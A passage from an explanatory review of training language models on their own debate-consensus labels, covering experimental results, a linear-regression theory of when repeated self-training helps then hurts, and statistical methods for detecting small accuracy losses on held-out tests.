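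MACA's experiments also show large differences between models. Samanta and colleagues compared votes on the copies' first answers with votes after debate. Each cell gives the change in accuracy of a single copy on MATH, then on GSM8K, in percentage points:

| Labels and training method | Qwen-2B | Llama-3B | Phi-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, GRPO | +18.0 / +24.5 | +5.3 / −22.3 | +6.1 / +4.8 | +7.5 / −13.5 |
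| First answers, DPO | +2.3 / +15.9 | +3.4 / +1.6 | +0.1 / +5.9 | +3.7 / +12.9 |
| After debate, DPO | +16.7 / +23.8 | +12.5 / +3.7 | +6.9 / +7.3 | +17.1 / +18.2 |

Both Llama models lost accuracy on GSM8K when they trained on first-answer votes with GRPO but gained accuracy when they trained on the same kind of votes with DPO, so bad labels alone can't explain the losses. With DPO, training on votes after debate beat training on first-answer votes in all eight comparisons, by 1.4 to 14.4 points. The debate versions also included the other copies' solutions in the training prompts, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from better labels and how much from the extra text.

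### Debate labels against true answers

The strongest evidence for majority labels comes from a direct comparison with true answers. Samanta and colleagues trained four models on MATH and GSM8K, once with labels from debates and once with the correct answers. Besides SFT, DPO and GRPO, they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but marks each solution as good or bad by itself, without needing pairs. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and task, one copy's accuracy was:

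| Training method | True answers | Debate labels | Combinations in which debate labels did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.7% | 36.2% | 5 of 8 |
| KTO | 40.2% | 48.9% | 4 of 8 |
| DPO | 49.1% | 51.5% | 6 of 8 |
| GRPO | 44.5% | 42.8% | 2 of 8 |

The untrained models averaged 37.3%. Debate labels did better in 17 of the 32 comparisons, about what we would expect if the two kinds of label were equally useful. Under GRPO, the method that Srivastava and colleagues use, true answers led by 1.7 points on average and did better in six of eight combinations.

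The large gap under KTO is misleading because it comes almost entirely from what looks like a failed run. Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.3% to 27.3% when it trained on true answers. But in a separate experiment, Samanta and colleagues used KTO to train the same model on three maths sets together, and it reached 76.8% on GSM8K with true answers and 76.0% with debate labels. Without Llama-3B, the average gap under KTO is 0.6 points.

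DPO with debate labels doubled the accuracy of a single copy of Llama-8B, from 22.9% to 46.4%. This is surprising because many of the labels must have been wrong. Before training, the model's debates reached the right answer on only 32.8% of the MATH test questions. If they did no better on the training questions, about two thirds of the labels were wrong.

This is partly because DPO learns from comparisons, so the winning solutions only have to be right more often than the losing ones, even if they are often wrong. In a sample of 742 problems, Samanta and colleagues found that majority-side solutions were right 68.0% of the time and minority-side solutions 28.1%. Choosing solutions by the model's own confidence worked less well, with high-confidence solutions right 51.5% of the time and low-confidence ones 33.2%.

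### Three rounds of debate training

Samanta and colleagues also repeated the whole cycle three times. The table shows each model's accuracy before training and after each round, in percent, for one copy answering alone and for the vote at the end of a debate:

| Model and task | Alone: untrained | 1 | 2 | 3 | Debate: untrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 19.3 | 32.4 | 47.4 | 41.2 | 48.6 |
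| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 44.2 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 27.9 | 40.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 64.6 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 57.4 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 44.9 | 32.8 | 58.2 | 60.4 | 59.8 |
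| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 85.6 |

Adding a third measure, the average accuracy of individual copies after they read each other's solutions, brings the number of settings to 24. Round 3 was best in 14, round 2 in nine and round 1 in one. Samanta and colleagues take this as evidence that repeated training keeps helping, with diminishing returns.

The count of 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. If all three rounds were equally good and their order were random, round 2 or 3 would still be best in about 16 of the 24 settings. The probability of 23 or more would be about 1 in 1,300 if the settings were independent, but they aren't, because each trained model contributes three related scores. For a copy alone, a later round was best in all eight cases, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. For the debate vote, a later round was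 best in seven of eight, and a result at least that strong would happen by chance about 20% of the time. In one of the eight copy-alone cases, Qwen-2B on GSM8K, rounds 2 and 3 differed by only 0.06 points, although both beat round 1.

The later gains were also small. The first round raised one copy's accuracy by 13.6 points on average, and the next two rounds together added 0.8. For the debate vote, the figures were 12.1 and 1.1 points. Each vote score has a standard error of about 2 points, so most changes after round 1 are too small to interpret separately.

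Accuracy fell between rounds 2 and 3 in ten of the 24 settings. Llama-3B and Phi-4B got worse at GSM8K by all three measures, and Llama-3B's debate vote dropped from 74.6% to 70.8%, below its first-round level. On MATH, its debate vote declined in both later rounds. These declines could be early signs of harm from wrong labels, or they could be noise.

Still, nothing in the table resembles a collapse, and the average continued to rise slightly. This is evidence that a second round of debate training doesn't usually do damage. It doesn't rule out damage in later rounds, since the clear decline in Wang and colleagues' R-Zero experiment came well after round 3. The table also covers only the tasks that the models trained on.

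### How much of the gain came from finishing answers

To save compute, Samanta and colleagues limited every answer to 256 tokens. The limit cut off 82.8% of the untrained Qwen-2B's answers on MATH. An answer that breaks off before its conclusion counts as wrong and can't match the consensus, so preference training treats it as an example to avoid. A model could therefore score much higher by learning to write shorter solutions, even if its reasoning stayed the same.

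Samanta and colleagues reply that the gains persist with longer token limits. They took models trained jointly on three maths sets and tested them with limits of 256 and then 512 tokens. The third set, MathQA, contains multiple-choice maths problems.

| Model and task | Untrained, 256 tokens | Gain, 256 tokens | Untrained, 512 tokens | Gain, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4% | +12.2 | 32.8% | +15.6 |
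| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0% | +27.8 | 47.4% | +24.6 |
| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 7.4% | +21.4 | 18.8% | +22.2 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0% | +21.2 | 60.8% | +6.4 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6% | +10.8 | 76.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 24.6% | +21.6 | 43.0% | +11.2 |

The reply holds for Qwen-2B, whose gains hardly changed, but less well for Llama-3B. With 512 tokens, Llama-3B lost most of its gain on MATH and all of its gain on GSM8K.

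In another test, they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, enough for every answer to finish. Training on GSM8K still improved Qwen-2B by 22.4 points, from 48.9% to 71.3%. Its gain on MATH shrank from 15.2 points to 6.3. Even without a tight limit, the trained models' answers were 22% to 36% shorter than the untrained models'.

Samanta and colleagues also estimate how much of each gain comes from better reasoning and how much from finishing more answers. They attribute at least 69% of every gain to reasoning, including all 12.2 points for Qwen-2B on MATH. But doubling the limit raised the untrained model's accuracy on that task by 22.4 points, nearly twice as much as training did, so that estimate can't be right.

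Learning the required answer format also helped. On CommonsenseQA, the untrained Qwen-2B scored 3.8%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and training raised its score by 59.6 points. Samanta and colleagues attribute 38.2 of those points to putting answers in the right format. On GPQA, the same model rose from 0.4% to 16.7%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A model needs to learn only once to finish within the 256-token limit, which would help explain why the first round gained so much and the later ones so little. Debate labels and true answers would both teach the model to finish in time, because an unfinished answer matches neither. The two kinds of label may therefore look more alike in these experiments than they would if longer answers were allowed. Repeating the comparison without a tight limit would test this.

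### How accurate labels need to be

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong labels over more rounds. A model learns to solve hard problems from labels it builds out of answers to simpler ones. The method uses no debate or vote, but errors can pass from one round to the next in the same way.

In one task, a small model finds routes through a grid of rooms. It begins with single rooms, and the training problems grow by one room per round for 12 rounds. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% ended with 19.4%. The difference in early accuracy matters because errors compound. If a 13-room route combined 13 independent single-room answers, it would be right 92% of the time for the first model and 5% for the second.

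In another task, Shin and colleagues trained a model over eight rounds to add long numbers. The labels came from splitting each number into blocks, adding the blocks separately and joining the results. This fails when a block's sum has an extra digit to carry. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, and joining them produces 33105 instead of 3405. Training on these labels improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, even though the model could add the individual blocks. When the researchers removed the problems with carries between blocks, accuracy kept improving, and the trained model could solve new problems with such carries. The damage came from a systematic error in the labels, as it does when a majority keeps making the same mistake.

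Labels can help even when many are wrong. Shin and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on questions that require several facts, such as what year the person who issued a certain proclamation died. In the first round, 45% of the labels were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest. All three models improved over three rounds, though the smallest improved the least. Models that trained on their own direct answers to the full questions made little progress.

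Shin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm wrong labels can do. With enough data and successful training, and if the model is capable of representing the correct solution,

new model's error ≤ 2 × label error.

A perfect model would disagree with the labels only where they are wrong. Successful training produces a model that disagrees with them no more often than that. In the worst case, all of its disagreements fall on correct labels and it also copies every wrong one, so its error rate is twice that of the labels.

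The proof doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so it also applies to majority votes on the training questions. It guarantees an improvement when the labels' error rate is less than half of the model's current error rate. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of three independent copies meets this condition only if each copy is right more than about 81% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the label error rate is 21.6%, which is more than half of the model's 30%, so improvement is possible but not guaranteed.

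The guarantee is conservative. It would allow an error of up to 70% for the largest Qwen3.5 model, whose labels were wrong 35% of the time, yet the model improved. Imperfect labels can also prepare a model for training with true answers. In a task that applies five successive operations to a string of letters, GRPO with true answers did not improve an untrained model, because the model never produced a correct solution to reward. After brief training on built-up labels, 77% of which were correct, the model solved some problems, and GRPO could then improve it steadily.

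## A mathematical model in which self-training first helps and then hurts

Experiments on language models have trouble separating drift, lost variety and wrong labels, because a single round of training can change all three. In a much simpler model, the error after each round can be calculated exactly. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, did this for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Repeated self-training removes noise that the first fit picked up from its labels, but it also wears away what that fit learned correctly. When the noise goes faster, the error falls at first and rises later. (The version at the ICML conference in 2026 has the title *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*.)

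### Fitting a model to its own predictions

Each example has *p* inputs, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them. In round 0, the learner receives *n* examples whose labels are the true answers plus random noise, and it fits weights to reproduce those labels. In every later round, it draws inputs for *n* new examples, labels them with its current predictions, and fits a new set of weights from scratch. After round 0, the labels add no new noise and no new information about the true answers.

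Each example has more inputs than there are examples, so many sets of weights reproduce the labels perfectly. The learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, and this choice causes both the benefit and the harm. If there were at least as many examples as inputs per example, each round would recover the previous weights.

To see the mechanism, suppose there are two inputs with true weights 0 and 5, and one noise-free example per round. The first example has inputs 1 and 2, so its label is 10. The learner picks weights of 2 and 4 because they also give 10 and their sum of squares is 20 instead of 25. The second weight has dropped from 5 to 4, and part of the signal is now assigned to the first input, whose weight should be 0.

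If the next example has inputs −1 and 2, the current weights give it the label 6, and the smallest weights that produce 6 are −1.2 and 2.4. If it has inputs 1 and 2 again, nothing changes. The second weight therefore ends at 2.4 or 4, which average 3.2, or 80% of 80% of the original 5. The 80% depends on how large the second input is compared with the first. If the inputs had been 1 and 10, the first fit would have kept 99% of the second weight.

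### Systematic and stochastic error

In the paper's simplest case, the inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where a direction is a fixed combination of inputs. In that one direction the variance is *s*, the *spike strength*, and the true answer depends on that direction alone. The other quantities are the signal power *r*², which is the sum of the squared true weights, the variance *σ*² of the noise in the first labels, and *τ* = *p*/*n* − 1, which measures how far the inputs outnumber the examples.

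For large *n* and *p*, the average squared error on new inputs after round *t* is the sum of two terms, *R*ₜ = *B*ₜ + *V*ₜ. The first is the systematic error,

*B*ₜ = *r*² *s* × (1 − (*s* / (*s* + *τ*))^(*t*+1))².

The fraction *s* / (*s* + *τ*) is the share of the true weight that remains after one fit. Round *t* ends after *t* + 1 fits, counting the first, so the bracket gives the share lost so far. Wu, Yang and Sun call this loss *signal forgetting*. The error it causes grows every round towards *r*²*s*, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

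The second term is the stochastic error. It starts at

*V*₀ = *σ*²/*τ* + *τ* *r*² *s* / (*s* + *τ*)²

and then follows

*V*ₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁ / (1 + *τ*) + *τ* *r*² *s*^(2*t*+1) / (*s* + *τ*)^(2*t*+2).

The first part of the update removes noise. Noise spreads over all *p* directions, but *n* examples can determine the weights in only *n* of them, so each fit keeps a fraction *n*/*p* = 1 / (1 + *τ*) of the noise. The second part is signal that has leaked into the wrong directions, like the first weight in the tiny case.

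We set *s* = 25, *τ* = 1, *r*² = 1 and *σ*² = 4. The number of inputs per example is then twice the number of examples, and one fit keeps 96% of the true weight but only half of the noise.

| Round | Systematic error | Stochastic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |

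The total error falls until round 3, when it is 73% below its starting value, and then rises. In round 4 the stochastic error falls by 0.25 but the systematic error rises by 0.27, so stopping one round late would add only about 0.02 to the total. By round 13 the total would be 4.49, higher than before self-training began.

The best round depends on the data. Raising the spike to 100 would move it from round 3 to round 5, because a stronger signal shrinks more slowly. Cutting the noise variance to 0.5 would move it to round 1, with less noise to remove.

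With no spike at all (*s* = 1), the U shape disappears. At *τ* = 1, every round then lowers the error if the noise variance is more than half the signal power, and otherwise every round raises it. Even the falling error is not much of a success, since the model starts out worse than one that always predicts zero and merely gets closer to it. (For other values of *τ*, the paper's appendix says that self-training helps when *r*²/*σ*² is below *τ*(1 + *τ*), but its main theorem implies a limit of (1 + *τ*)/*τ*.)

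Ridge regression can also remove the noise. It fits the original labels once, with a penalty on large weights. By the paper's general formulas, the best penalty would bring the error in the worked example down to about 0.85, compared with 1.09 after three rounds of self-training. In the paper's simulations, self-training did better than ridge regression with the best penalty only as the spike became very strong.

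### How one task can gain while another loses

Real data has many patterns of different strengths. Wu, Yang and Sun extend the theorem to several exceptional directions and find that each retains a fraction (*s* / (*s* + *τ*))^(*t*+1) of its signal. With *τ* = 1, a strong direction with *s* = 25 still has 85% of its signal after round 3, while a weak one with *s* = 2 has 20%.

Suppose one model predicts two quantities from the same inputs. The first depends only on the strong component and the second only on the weak one, each with a signal power of 1. The extended theorem gives these total errors:

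| Round | Strong, noise 4 | Weak, noise 4 | Strong, noise 0.5 | Weak, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.07 | 4.44 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.83 | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 2.14 | 0.49 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.88 | 0.65 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.81 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.82 | 1.17 | 1.71 |

When the first labels are very noisy, both tasks improve, even though the model is losing most of the weak signal. The improvement on the weak task means little, because always predicting zero would give an error of 2.00. When the labels are cleaner, the first round helps the strong task and hurts the weak one. The average of the two errors stays at 0.76, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss both changes.

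The pattern resembles some of the language-model results. Qwen-7B was already strong on GSM8K and got worse at it in the first round, as the theory would predict for a model with little noise to remove. Luo, Wang and colleagues' model got better at maths but worse at spatial understanding. But nobody has measured anything like a spike strength for a language model's skills, so the theory can't predict which skills will decline.

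### Estimating the best round without new answers

The formulas require the true signal and the noise level, which a developer wouldn't know. The usual solution is a validation set. Wu, Yang and Sun instead estimate the error from the original noisy examples, using a method they call *iterated generalized cross-validation*.

The difficulty is that the first model has already seen those labels and has partly fitted their noise. Later models inherit some of this, so their errors on the original examples look too small. For each example with noisy label *y*, the method therefore computes

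corrected error = (*y* − prediction after round *t*) + *M*ₜ × (*y* − prediction after round 0),

where *M*ₜ = *h*ₜ / (1 − *h*₀). Here *h*ₜ is the average amount by which the round-*t* prediction for an original example would change if that example's own label rose by 1. The paper computes it from the inputs of all the rounds.

Suppose an example has the label 10, the first model predicts 9, and the round-2 model predicts 7. If *h*₀ is 0.8 and *h*₂ is 0.2, then *M*₂ is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, and the corrected error is 3 + 1 = 4. This is roughly how far off the round-2 model would have been if the example had been left out of the first training set. The method squares the corrected errors, averages them over all the original examples, and picks the round with the lowest average.

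Wu, Yang and Sun prove that, with enough data, this average approaches the true error plus the noise variance *σ*². The extra term is the same in every round, so it doesn't affect which round is chosen. In the worked example, the estimates would approach 8.07, 6.19, 5.37, 5.09, 5.10 and 5.28, with the minimum still at round 3. A real data set would probably be too small to tell rounds 3 and 4 apart, but choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

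In simulations with 500 examples per round and a small ridge penalty, the estimate followed the measured error closely over 15 rounds. Without the penalty, the first model reproduces every label exactly, so its errors are 0 and *h*₀ is 1, which makes the correction 0 divided by 0. The paper handles this case by taking the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

The method saves the developer from collecting new answers, but it assumes that the errors in the original labels are random and independent. If the labels share a mistake that can be predicted from the inputs, the estimate includes that mistake as part of the truth. The method also assumes that each round is a linear operation on the previous weights, which is not true of a language model.

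### The same curve in other models

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gave the first theoretical analysis of self-distillation, in which a model trains on the predictions of an earlier model with the same architecture. It showed that each round leaves the model fewer basic patterns with which to build its solution. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, but more leave the model too simple to fit the data.

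Debate training usually produces a definite answer, not a number with a small error, so classification is a closer comparison. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied a linear classifier that sorts points from two overlapping clouds when some of the labels have been flipped at random. The classifier relabels the same points each round. With 40% of the labels flipped, plenty of data and the best settings for each round, three rounds brought the error close to that of a classifier trained on clean labels.

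But with a very heavy penalty on the weights and too little data, endless repetition reduced the classifier to guessing. This happens when the number of examples per input dimension is below the square of the clouds' variance. With one example per dimension and a variance of 1.2, for instance, 1 is below 1.44. The classifier picked up most of the signal in the first few rounds, and stopping when the signal peaked did about as well as tuning every setting in every round. (These results come from a method borrowed from physics that isn't a rigorous proof, though simulations agree with it.)

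Takanami and colleagues also compared labels that give only the predicted class with labels that give its probability. The class-only labels removed noise nearly as well in most conditions. A consensus label likewise records only the answer, such as $18, and not the copies' confidence in it.

Wu, Yang and Sun also looked for the U shape in a neural network. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels corrupted. They then trained each new copy of the network on labels that the previous copy had given to fresh photographs. The test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% by round 2, then rose to 45.0%. This rise of 1.4 points is about twice the standard error of a difference between two such scores, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the error fell throughout the four rounds, as the theory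 predicts when there is much noise to remove.

### What doesn't carry over to debate training

The regression's first labels are true answers plus random noise, so they contain outside information, and their errors tend to cancel out. Debate training has no such labels, even in the first round, because it trains on the copies' consensus. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a consensus has no independent guarantee of being correct. Mistakes that the copies share, such as forgetting Janet's muffins, don't cancel out.

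Some wrong votes may still behave like random noise. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares training on majority votes with training on true answers, and finds that a question's own training signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A single wrong label therefore does little to reinforce the wrong answer to its own question. The effect depends on whether many wrong labels push the model in the same direction. On held-out problems where the majority vote was wrong at first, it became right about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. Training on true answers still produced better majority votes in the end, and the paper predicts that majority labels will fail where mistakes are widely shared or where training returns to the same questions too often.

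The vote also filters the model's training data, whereas the regression learns from all of its own predictions. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear regression in which an outside checker has an estimate of the true weights and rejects any self-generated example that is too far from it. Over many rounds, the model converges on the checker's estimate.

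Suppose the true weight is 10, the checker's estimate is 9, and the model's first estimate is 13. If each round of training halves the distance between the model's estimate and 9, the model's estimate moves to 11, 10, 9.5 and then 9.25. Its error falls from 3 to 1 to 0, then rises to 0.5 and 0.75. The error again follows a U shape, but this time because the model's estimate passes the true weight as it approaches the checker's wrong estimate. With a perfect checker, the error would keep shrinking.

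Yi and colleagues also tested a filter on a language model with 135 million weights that summarised news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that best matched human-written ones and retrained it on those. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while without the filter they fluctuated around the starting level. The human-written summaries gave the filter information that the model didn't have. A vote among copies of the model adds no outside information, and the vote's "belief" changes whenever the model does, so the proof that the model settles on a fixed point doesn't apply.

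The remaining difference is where each round starts. The regression learner loses signal because it fits its weights from scratch each round. If it started from the previous weights, it would already reproduce every label, and training would change nothing. Srivastava and colleagues' models continue from the previous round, so the regression's form of forgetting can't directly explain their losses. Their models change because of the vote, which the regression leaves out. The theory is therefore a reason to expect that a best stopping point can exist, but not that it will fall at round 3 or any other particular round.

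## What held-out tasks can detect

A developer can find the best point to stop training a language model by testing it on held-out tasks after each round. Such a test can reveal a loss of accuracy whatever its cause. It can also miss a real loss or show a false one, depending on which questions it contains, how many there are, and whether the model has seen them before.

### Four kinds of held-out questions

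| Held-out questions | What they test | Example for a model trained on GSM8K's training problems |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the trained task | Has the model learned more than the examples? | GSM8K's 1,319 test problems |
| Altered versions of the same questions | Does the skill survive small changes? | GSM-Plus |
| Different tasks | What else has changed? | ARC, CommonsenseQA |
| A sealed test set | What is the final result? | Questions that nobody uses until every choice is made |

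A model that does much better on practised questions than on new ones may have overfitted, but the gap can exist before debate training starts. Srivastava and colleagues report that Qwen-1.5B, before any such training, got 81.6% of GSM8K's training problems right and only 62.8% of its test problems. All six models started with a gap of between 2 and 19 points, probably because their developers had already used the training problems. The sign of overfitting from debate training is therefore a gap that widens from round to round.

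For altered questions, Li and colleagues use the *performance drop rate*, which is 1 minus the accuracy on the altered questions divided by the accuracy on the originals. For GPT-4 it is 1 − 85.6/93.3, or about 8%. The rate can improve because a model gets worse at the original questions. This was the main reason Qwen-7B's rate fell from 24% to 21% after training on GSM8K. Li and colleagues' other measure is the share of pairs in which the model solves both the original question and the altered one, which a loss on the originals can't raise.

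Only tasks from other subjects can reveal harm outside the trained subject, and only in the subjects tested. Srivastava and colleagues tested school maths, science and everyday knowledge, so their results don't show whether the models became worse at programming or at following instructions.

Developers consult the other three kinds while they choose settings and rounds, so only the sealed test set can give a fair final score.

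### Why the reward and the average are not enough

The training reward is available at every step without extra testing, but it also rises when copies of a model agree on a wrong answer. A sudden jump in the reward, like the one in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run, can be a useful warning, but finding out whether accuracy rose or fell requires comparing the model's answers with the correct ones.

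A check called "validation" may not measure accuracy. In the earlier version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues give an algorithm that stops when the "validation reward" improves by less than 1%. Unless they replaced the consensus labels with true answers for this check, it would measure agreement on new questions.

Averaging over tasks can hide a loss too. After one round on GSM-Plus, Llama-3B gained 3.8 points on GSM8K, 1.9 on ARC-Easy and 3.5 on CommonsenseQA, but lost 3.9 on ARC-Challenge, for an average gain of 1.3 points.

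A task's overall score can also hide losses within the task. The reward in Srivastava and colleagues' appendix gives half a point for answering with a number, which could discourage the right response to GSM-Plus questions that leave out a necessary fact. If accuracy on this kind of question fell by 20 points while the other seven kinds rose by 3 points each, the overall score would still rise slightly. Wu, Li and Liu found that their DPO-trained models improved on algebra problems overall but got worse on the hardest ones. Separate scores for each task, and for each kind or level of question within it, would show such losses.

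### Is a 0.9-point drop real?

Between the first and second rounds, Qwen-1.5B's best score on GSM8K fell from 73.09% to 72.18%, or from 964 to 952 correct answers out of 1,319.

A score on a limited number of questions depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The *standard error* is the typical size of this random variation. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions,

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √( 0.73 × 0.27 / 1,319 ) = 0.012,

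or 1.2 percentage points. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.7 points, nearly twice the size of the drop.

Because they took the same test, a *paired comparison* is possible. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to tell them apart. The evidence is in the answers that changed. Suppose 60 answers turned from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, for the net loss of 12. If the models were equally good, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the difference between the two counts would typically be about √(60 + 48), or 10.4. The test statistic is

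*z* = (60 − 48) / √(60 + 48) = 1.15.

By convention, a result counts as statistically significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A *z* of 1.15 is well short of that. This method is called McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses an exact version based on coin-flip probabilities. By that version, two equally good models would differ by at least this much 29% of the time.

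The net loss alone doesn't settle the matter, because the same 12 answers can be strong or weak evidence:

| Turned wrong | Turned right | Net loss | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 12 | 2.45 |
| 60 | 48 | 12 | 1.15 |
| 136 | 124 | 12 | 0.74 |

Srivastava and colleagues published only total scores, so readers can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that can help when only totals are available. The standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's own score. For GSM8K that is 1.2 points, as in the last row. Models from successive training rounds may be more alike than Wang's pairs, in which case fewer answers would change.

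A drop that isn't significant may still be real. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the usual 95% interval for paired scores as the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 60 and 48 changed answers, this interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.6. A developer who could tolerate a loss of at most 2 points couldn't conclude from this test that the second round was safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes the tolerable difference in advance and tests whether the true difference lies within it. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any apparent change must be noise. A developer could run the same check before debate training by testing the model twice and counting how many answers change.

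### How many questions a small drop needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a paired test needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (share of answers that change) / (drop)²

questions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the chance of detection. These are the results for a model that starts at 73%:

| Comparison | Questions for a 1-point drop | Questions for a 3-point drop |
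|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 8% of answers change | 6,400 | 700 |
| Same questions, 20% of answers change | 15,500 | 1,700 |
| Separate questions for each model | 30,900 | 3,400 |

The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the drop, so detecting a loss a third as large takes nine times as many questions. The smallest drop that GSM8K's 1,319 test problems can reliably detect is about 2.2 to 3.4 points, depending on how many answers change. In Srivastava and colleagues' second round, no model's best GSM8K score fell by more than 1.5 points, so the test would miss most such losses even if they were real. For the 500-question tests that Subramaniam and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues used, the smallest reliably detectable drop at this accuracy is about 3.6 to 5.6 points.

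Asking each question several times is easier than collecting more questions. Wang separates noise from the choice of questions from noise due to the model's random choice of words. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the second. On MATH-500, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from the random choice of words. If it were exactly half on GSM8K, eight answers per question would cut the standard error of a paired difference from 1.2 points to about 0.7, and the test could reliably detect a drop of 1.9 points instead of 3.4.

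Averaging scores over neighbouring saved versions of a model also makes differences easier to detect. In one of Wang's examples, two training methods differed with a *z* of 1.7 on a 500-problem programming test, and averaging over five consecutive versions raised it to 3.5. But averaging can blur a short peak or a sudden collapse.

Wang also warns that a smooth curve isn't necessarily reliable. If a developer uses the same questions after every round, the curve doesn't show how much the scores would vary with other questions. Two models' curves can stay apart throughout training because one model happens to suit those questions.

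Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The 2,400-question version of GSM-Plus contains eight variations of each original problem, and a model that misunderstands the original will probably fail several of them. That implies 300 original problems, although the code page by Li and colleagues lists 200. If results within a group of eight have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of a score grows by a factor of √(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 1.8, from 0.9 points to 1.6. One remedy is to resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with reworded questions. For GSM-Plus, a developer would repeatedly draw original problems at random, each with all its variations, and measure how much the difference between two models' scores varies.

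### False alarms when there are several tasks

Testing more tasks gives more chances to notice a loss and more chances to imagine one. If nothing has changed and a developer tests five tasks independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226,

or about 23%. Repeating all five tests after each of five rounds would make 25 tests, and if those were independent too, the chance would be 72%.

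The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five tasks, each test uses a 1% threshold, and the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even when the tests are not independent, as with GSM8K and GSM-Plus, whose questions are related.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and misses fewer real losses. A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the model is the same. Suppose the five tasks have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.004 is below 0.01 and 0.011 is below 0.0125, but 0.028 is above 0.0167, so two tasks count as changed. Bonferroni's correction would flag only the first, because it compares every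 p-value with 0.01.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's method and the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. Benjamini-Hochberg would flag three of these five tasks. The library applies either correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 questions and found that sound claims about their ranking required both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

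Corrections make real losses harder to detect. With a 1% threshold, a test needs about 50% more questions to keep its 80% chance of detecting a real loss. Missing a real loss may harm a developer more than a false alarm, which only means running another test. A sensible compromise is to retest a task on fresh questions when its loss is significant before correction.

### Differences between training runs

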